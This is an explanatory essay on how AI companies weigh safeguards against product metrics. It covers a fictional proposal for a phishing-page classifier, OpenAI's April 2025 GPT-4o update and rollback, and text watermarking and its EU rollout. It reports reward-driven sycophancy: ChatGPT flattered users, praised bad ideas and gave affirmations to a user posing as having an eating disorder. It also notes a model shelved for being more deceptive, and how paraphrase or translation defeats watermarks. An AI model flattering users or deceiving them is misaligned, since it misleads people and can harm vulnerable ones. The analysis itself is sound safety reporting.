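A company can be legally responsible for an AI system without having technical control over it. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses take effect, organisations using AI systems for purposes such as some medical products and credit decisions will need competent people to oversee them. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, can take on the heavier duties of a provider. It could then be answerable for a model whose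 safeguards it can't inspect, so it has good reason to demand documentation from the developer.

### A sample proposal

The company and all the figures in the proposal below are invented. The company's website builder runs on another firm's model, and scammers have been using the builder to make fake bank login pages. The safeguards team is asking the product manager to approve a classifier.

| Item | Proposal |
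|---|---|
| Decision requested | Let the classifier hold suspicious pages for review on 10% of traffic from 11 January 2027, and on all traffic from 25 January if it stays within the limits below. |
| Problem | Banks and browser companies report about 30 fake login pages a week. Each takes support staff 45 minutes to remove, and a payment partner has complained twice. |
| How it works | The classifier reads each finished page before publication. It needs no change to the developer's model. |
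| Evidence of harm prevented | In a two-week shadow trial, it flagged 1,680 of 2.8 million pages, and reviewers judged 420 of them to be scams. It had flagged 48 of the 60 scam pages that outsiders reported. For similar pages, the true catch rate is probably between 68% and 89%. |
| Legitimate use lost | It would hold about 90 harmless pages a day, or one in 2,200. A third belong to web agencies that work for banks, so verified agencies will be exempt. |
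| Speed and reliability | It adds 0.3 seconds to publishing, which now takes about 4 seconds. If it doesn't respond within 2 seconds, the page goes live and the classifier checks it afterwards. |
| Running cost | Computing costs $40 a day. Reviewing flagged pages takes six hours a day, but support staff should save about two and a half hours on removals. |
| Work for the product team | The code is ready and passes the publishing system's tests. One engineer needs two days to review it. |
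| Handling false positives | The customer sees a notice and can ask for a review. Support staff reply within four working hours and can release the page themselves. |
| Owner after launch | The safeguards engineering lead owns accuracy and alerts. The product manager owns the notice and the appeals process. |
| Limits | If the classifier holds more than 0.075% of pages wrongly for two days running, the product manager can loosen it without asking. Switching it off takes both owners' agreement. |
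| Known gaps | It won't catch scams without a login page, and scammers may learn to disguise theirs. |
| Review | On 1 March, both owners decide whether to keep, narrow or remove it. The safeguards team will recommend removal if it catches fewer than half of the scam pages that outsiders report. |

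## Two cases where safety concerns met product metrics

In 2024, Google used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to check whether a hidden watermark made Gemini's text worse. In April 2025, OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of ratings when it decided to release a ChatGPT update, which it withdrew within days because the update made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily. The ratings worked fairly well for Google but were misleading for OpenAI, largely because people who can tell when an answer reads badly often can't tell when flattery is harming them.

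### What changed in the GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Staff often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into an update and evaluated the result.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals scored the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information between conversations.

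OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the reward and the main signal for the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, at 0.76 to 0.54. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. Training would favour flattery once approval counted for more than 37.5%. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

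### Why OpenAI launched it

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. The users who received the update seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers had told the company that the model "felt" slightly off, but their impressions could not block a launch. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions, but decided to launch it since users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

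*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. It reports that the company called the winning version HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often people returned had become an important measure for the product team. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

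The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss it, apparently before the launch. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But the decision to launch is harder to defend if staff had identified sycophancy than if they had only felt a vague unease, especially since OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, already discouraged it.

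### How OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Complaints came quickly. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

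By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving acceptably. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, then on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, which Sam Altman had implied was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. Those cases weren't confined to the few days when HH was live, so they are evidence about ChatGPT's behaviour over a longer period, rather than the effect of one update.

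### Why user approval hid the harm

Unlike most product faults, sycophancy can raise ratings, because users enjoy it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them to look preferable without giving better answers. Sycophancy will therefore tend to look like an improvement in an A/B test.

The trial also shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model partly for earning thumbs-ups, then counted thumbs-ups to judge whether the model had improved. If users overrate flattery, both measurements have the same error. An independent check would have needed different evidence, such as how often the model endorsed bad plans and false claims. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

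A user rates an answer within seconds, but may act on bad advice weeks later. OpenAI admitted in its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 100,000 people, that would be 70 people. If a new version drove all 70 away, the share of users who returned would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, and a slight increase among everyone else would hide the drop. They might instead use the product more, which would be more worrying. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes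 on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since struggling people may turn to a chatbot more often, but a company can't treat frequent use as proof that its product helps people.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's second post-mortem lists six process changes, and the first lists a few others, including more choice of personality. The evidence that OpenAI kept these promises is uneven, partly because some concern internal judgements.

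| Promise | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let behaviour problems such as deception block a launch, even if user trials look good | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor |
| Improve offline tests and A/B trials, and test for sycophancy before launch | The GPT-5 system card reports a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI later developed its method of simulating deployment |
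| Measure how well models follow the Model Spec | Some of the behaviour in these tests falls under it, but overall coverage is unclear |
| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Hard to verify from outside |
| Sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch | Unclear |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Unclear |
| Let users choose among personalities | Available by November 2025, with options such as "candid" and "quirky" |

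The Astra decision is the best evidence of a real change, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do with another model that, like HH, had a fault its first users liked.

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o did. It still failed to detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, though OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

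But the pressure that had favoured HH soon returned. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. A product team can pursue that goal without making the model sycophantic, but the goal gives the team a reason to favour changes that bring users back.

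### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a safeguard against passing off AI text as human writing. It is a useful second case because users don't benefit much from it directly, and some would rather not have it.

A language model chooses each token partly at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and the choice would hardly matter to the reader. A watermark uses a secret key to make many such choices, leaving a pattern that software with the key can detect.

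Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text does this with a small tournament, as Dathathri, See and colleagues explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). A version with only one round works like this:

1. The software combines the previous four tokens with the secret key and uses the result to give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1.
2. It draws two words at random, using the model's normal probabilities. They may be the same word.
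3. The word with the higher score wins. If the scores are equal, the software picks one at random.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. "Grey" can win only if both draws are "grey", which happens 25% of the time, so "overcast" appears 75% of the time. The scores might be reversed after different preceding words, so each word still appears half the time when averaged over many contexts.

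To check a passage, the detector recalculates the scores and averages them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5. With one round, watermarked text should average:

0.5 + 0.25 × chance that the two draws differ

In the weather example, the draws differ half the time, so the average is 0.625. Over 100 such choices, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so watermarked text would typically score 2.5 standard deviations above ordinary text. Over 20 choices, it would score only about 1.1 standard deviations above, too little to be confident that the text is watermarked. Google generally uses 30 rounds in its experiments, so each word provides more evidence than in this example.

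The formula also explains why watermarks work badly on facts and code. If the model is 99% sure of the next word, the two draws differ only 2% of the time, and the average score barely rises. Rewriting a passage also weakens the signal, because it replaces words chosen using the key and changes the context for the words after them.

### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it released one. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that staff had debated the watermark for about two years and that it had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," a person familiar with the project told the newspaper, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*.

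In April 2023, a survey OpenAI commissioned found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report, as quoted by Willison (2024). But 69% of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to lead to false accusations of cheating, Digital Trends reports. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, according to the Journal.

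Other outlets reworded that last figure. The Decoder (2024) wrote that a detector would put off nearly a third of users, while Digital Trends wrote that 30% would drop ChatGPT for another model. Using a product less is a much milder reaction than abandoning it, and the condition about a rival matters because it would no longer apply if every company had to add a watermark.

OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to sales. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reports that, according to the company, the watermark survived paraphrasing well, but people could easily defeat it by translating the text or rewording it with another model. Some employees worried that detection would stigmatise people who use AI because English isn't their first language, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT*. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason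 counted. The survey could at most show what users expected to do, since none had faced the choice it described.

### Google's live test

Google tested a watermark by sending a random share of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then comparing ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

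The evidence is a little weaker than one might expect from 20 million responses, because most people don't rate most answers. If users rated 1% of the responses and 80% of the ratings were positive, the trial would have about 100,000 ratings on each side and a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points. That would still rule out any large loss of quality.

Google backed this up with a controlled study in which people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from a smaller model, Gemma 7B. They found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness, relevance, grammar or overall quality. The watermark slowed text generation on that model by 0.57%. In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, said that a sophisticated method is useless if it can't run at the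 scale of real AI products.

These results apply to a version of SynthID-Text designed to preserve quality. A tournament with more than two words in each match leaves a stronger signal but makes the text somewhat worse. Even the version Google uses slightly reduces the variety among answers to the same prompt, which someone rating a single answer wouldn't notice.

The trial didn't resolve the question in OpenAI's survey. Google chose at random which queries got watermarked answers, so the same person could receive answers with and without a watermark, and the comparison couldn't show whether watermarking makes people use Gemini less. Ratings of an answer also don't show how its reader would feel about a teacher or employer being able to detect the watermark.

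Google has watermarked text in the Gemini app since 2024. It has also released its watermarking tool, SynthID-Text, as open source for developers to use in their own models. It is less clear whether text from Gemini's API carries the watermark by default.

### The legal duty that changed the decision

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a way that software can recognise. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, as Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports.

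The Act imposes a separate, narrower duty to tell readers that text is AI-generated. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this duty generally applies only to published text that informs the public about matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if someone with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text. A company that uses Claude to draft an ordinary email therefore doesn't have to label it, even though Anthropic has to watermark it.

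California's transparency rules took effect the same week, but they require marking only for images, video and audio, so they aren't the reason for the new text watermarks.

According to Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking*, the EU hasn't set a clear legal benchmark for how well a watermark must work. This leaves companies some room to choose a weak watermark.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

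On 14 August 2026, Anthropic explained its watermark, which uses a version of SynthID-Text. The company says it adopted the watermark to comply with the EU law. It applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit it to one region. By early December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covered models from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, though some older models may not carry it reliably when developers change certain settings. Anthropic limits access to the detector to some business customers and to eligible organisations, such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

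Anthropic relies on Google's studies and its own internal tests as evidence that the watermark doesn't harm quality, but its explanation gives no figures for the internal tests. Using Google's result is reasonable because both systems change only how the software makes a random choice. But Claude is a different model, so a trial with Claude's users would be better evidence.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim on its support page than these studies can support, saying that the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of an answer. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) holds the company to that standard, arguing that a writing tool shouldn't sacrifice any quality to embed clues about where text came from. No trial could prove that a watermark meets this standard, because a finding of no significant difference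 can't rule out a very small one. Most users would probably accept a loss too small to detect across millions of responses, but not all of them have agreed to it.

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company has limited the default rollout to eligible EU users of ChatGPT and its coding agent, while API customers anywhere can switch the watermark on for some models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

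OpenAI's test results support some of its earlier caution. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Replacing a tenth of the words in the longer passages with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to a quarter cut it to 17%. At the same false positive rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100. The users who expected false accusations had reason to, but restricting the detector reduces that risk more directly than withholding the watermark does.

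### What each company measured

| | GPT-4o update | OpenAI's early watermark | Google's watermark | Anthropic's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main user evidence | Ratings, preferences and daily return | Survey answers | Ratings of live responses | Google's ratings, plus internal tests |
| Stated or observed | Observed | Stated | Observed | Observed, mostly by Google |
| Known objections | Expert testers disliked its tone | Staff feared unfair effects, and users feared false accusations | None reported before launch | Critics objected after the announcement |
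| Could they stop it? | OpenAI could have held it back but didn't | They contributed to a long delay | Not known | Only within the limits of the law |
| Did a live trial settle it? | It favoured the wrong decision | No trial reported | Yes for quality, no for usage | No live trial of its own reported |

The GPT-4o trial shows that a company can observe users' behaviour accurately and still misread it, even though observed behaviour is usually better evidence than a survey. Users did prefer HH, but OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was good for them. Google, by contrast, asked users about something they were well placed to judge, and it hadn't trained the watermark to win their approval.

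Product metrics also leave out most of the benefit of safeguards like watermarks, which goes to teachers, editors and readers who don't rate the original answer. A watermark can worsen user metrics but normally can't improve them, so a company that requires every change to improve them would never adopt one. Google needed only to show that its watermark did no noticeable harm, which is a fairer standard for a safeguard that mainly protects people other than the user.

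The rollouts of 2026 could test what OpenAI's users said in the 2023 survey. Inside the EU, the law removes most of the advantage of switching to a rival. Elsewhere, Claude's text carries a watermark and ChatGPT's usually doesn't, which is close to the situation in the survey, with Anthropic in OpenAI's place. If many people care as much as they said, Anthropic's usage outside the EU should be lower than it would have been without the watermark. That effect is hard to separate from the effects of new models and price changes because Anthropic introduced the watermark for everyone at once. Introducing it for randomly chosen users first, and telling them about it, would have given a much clearer answer.
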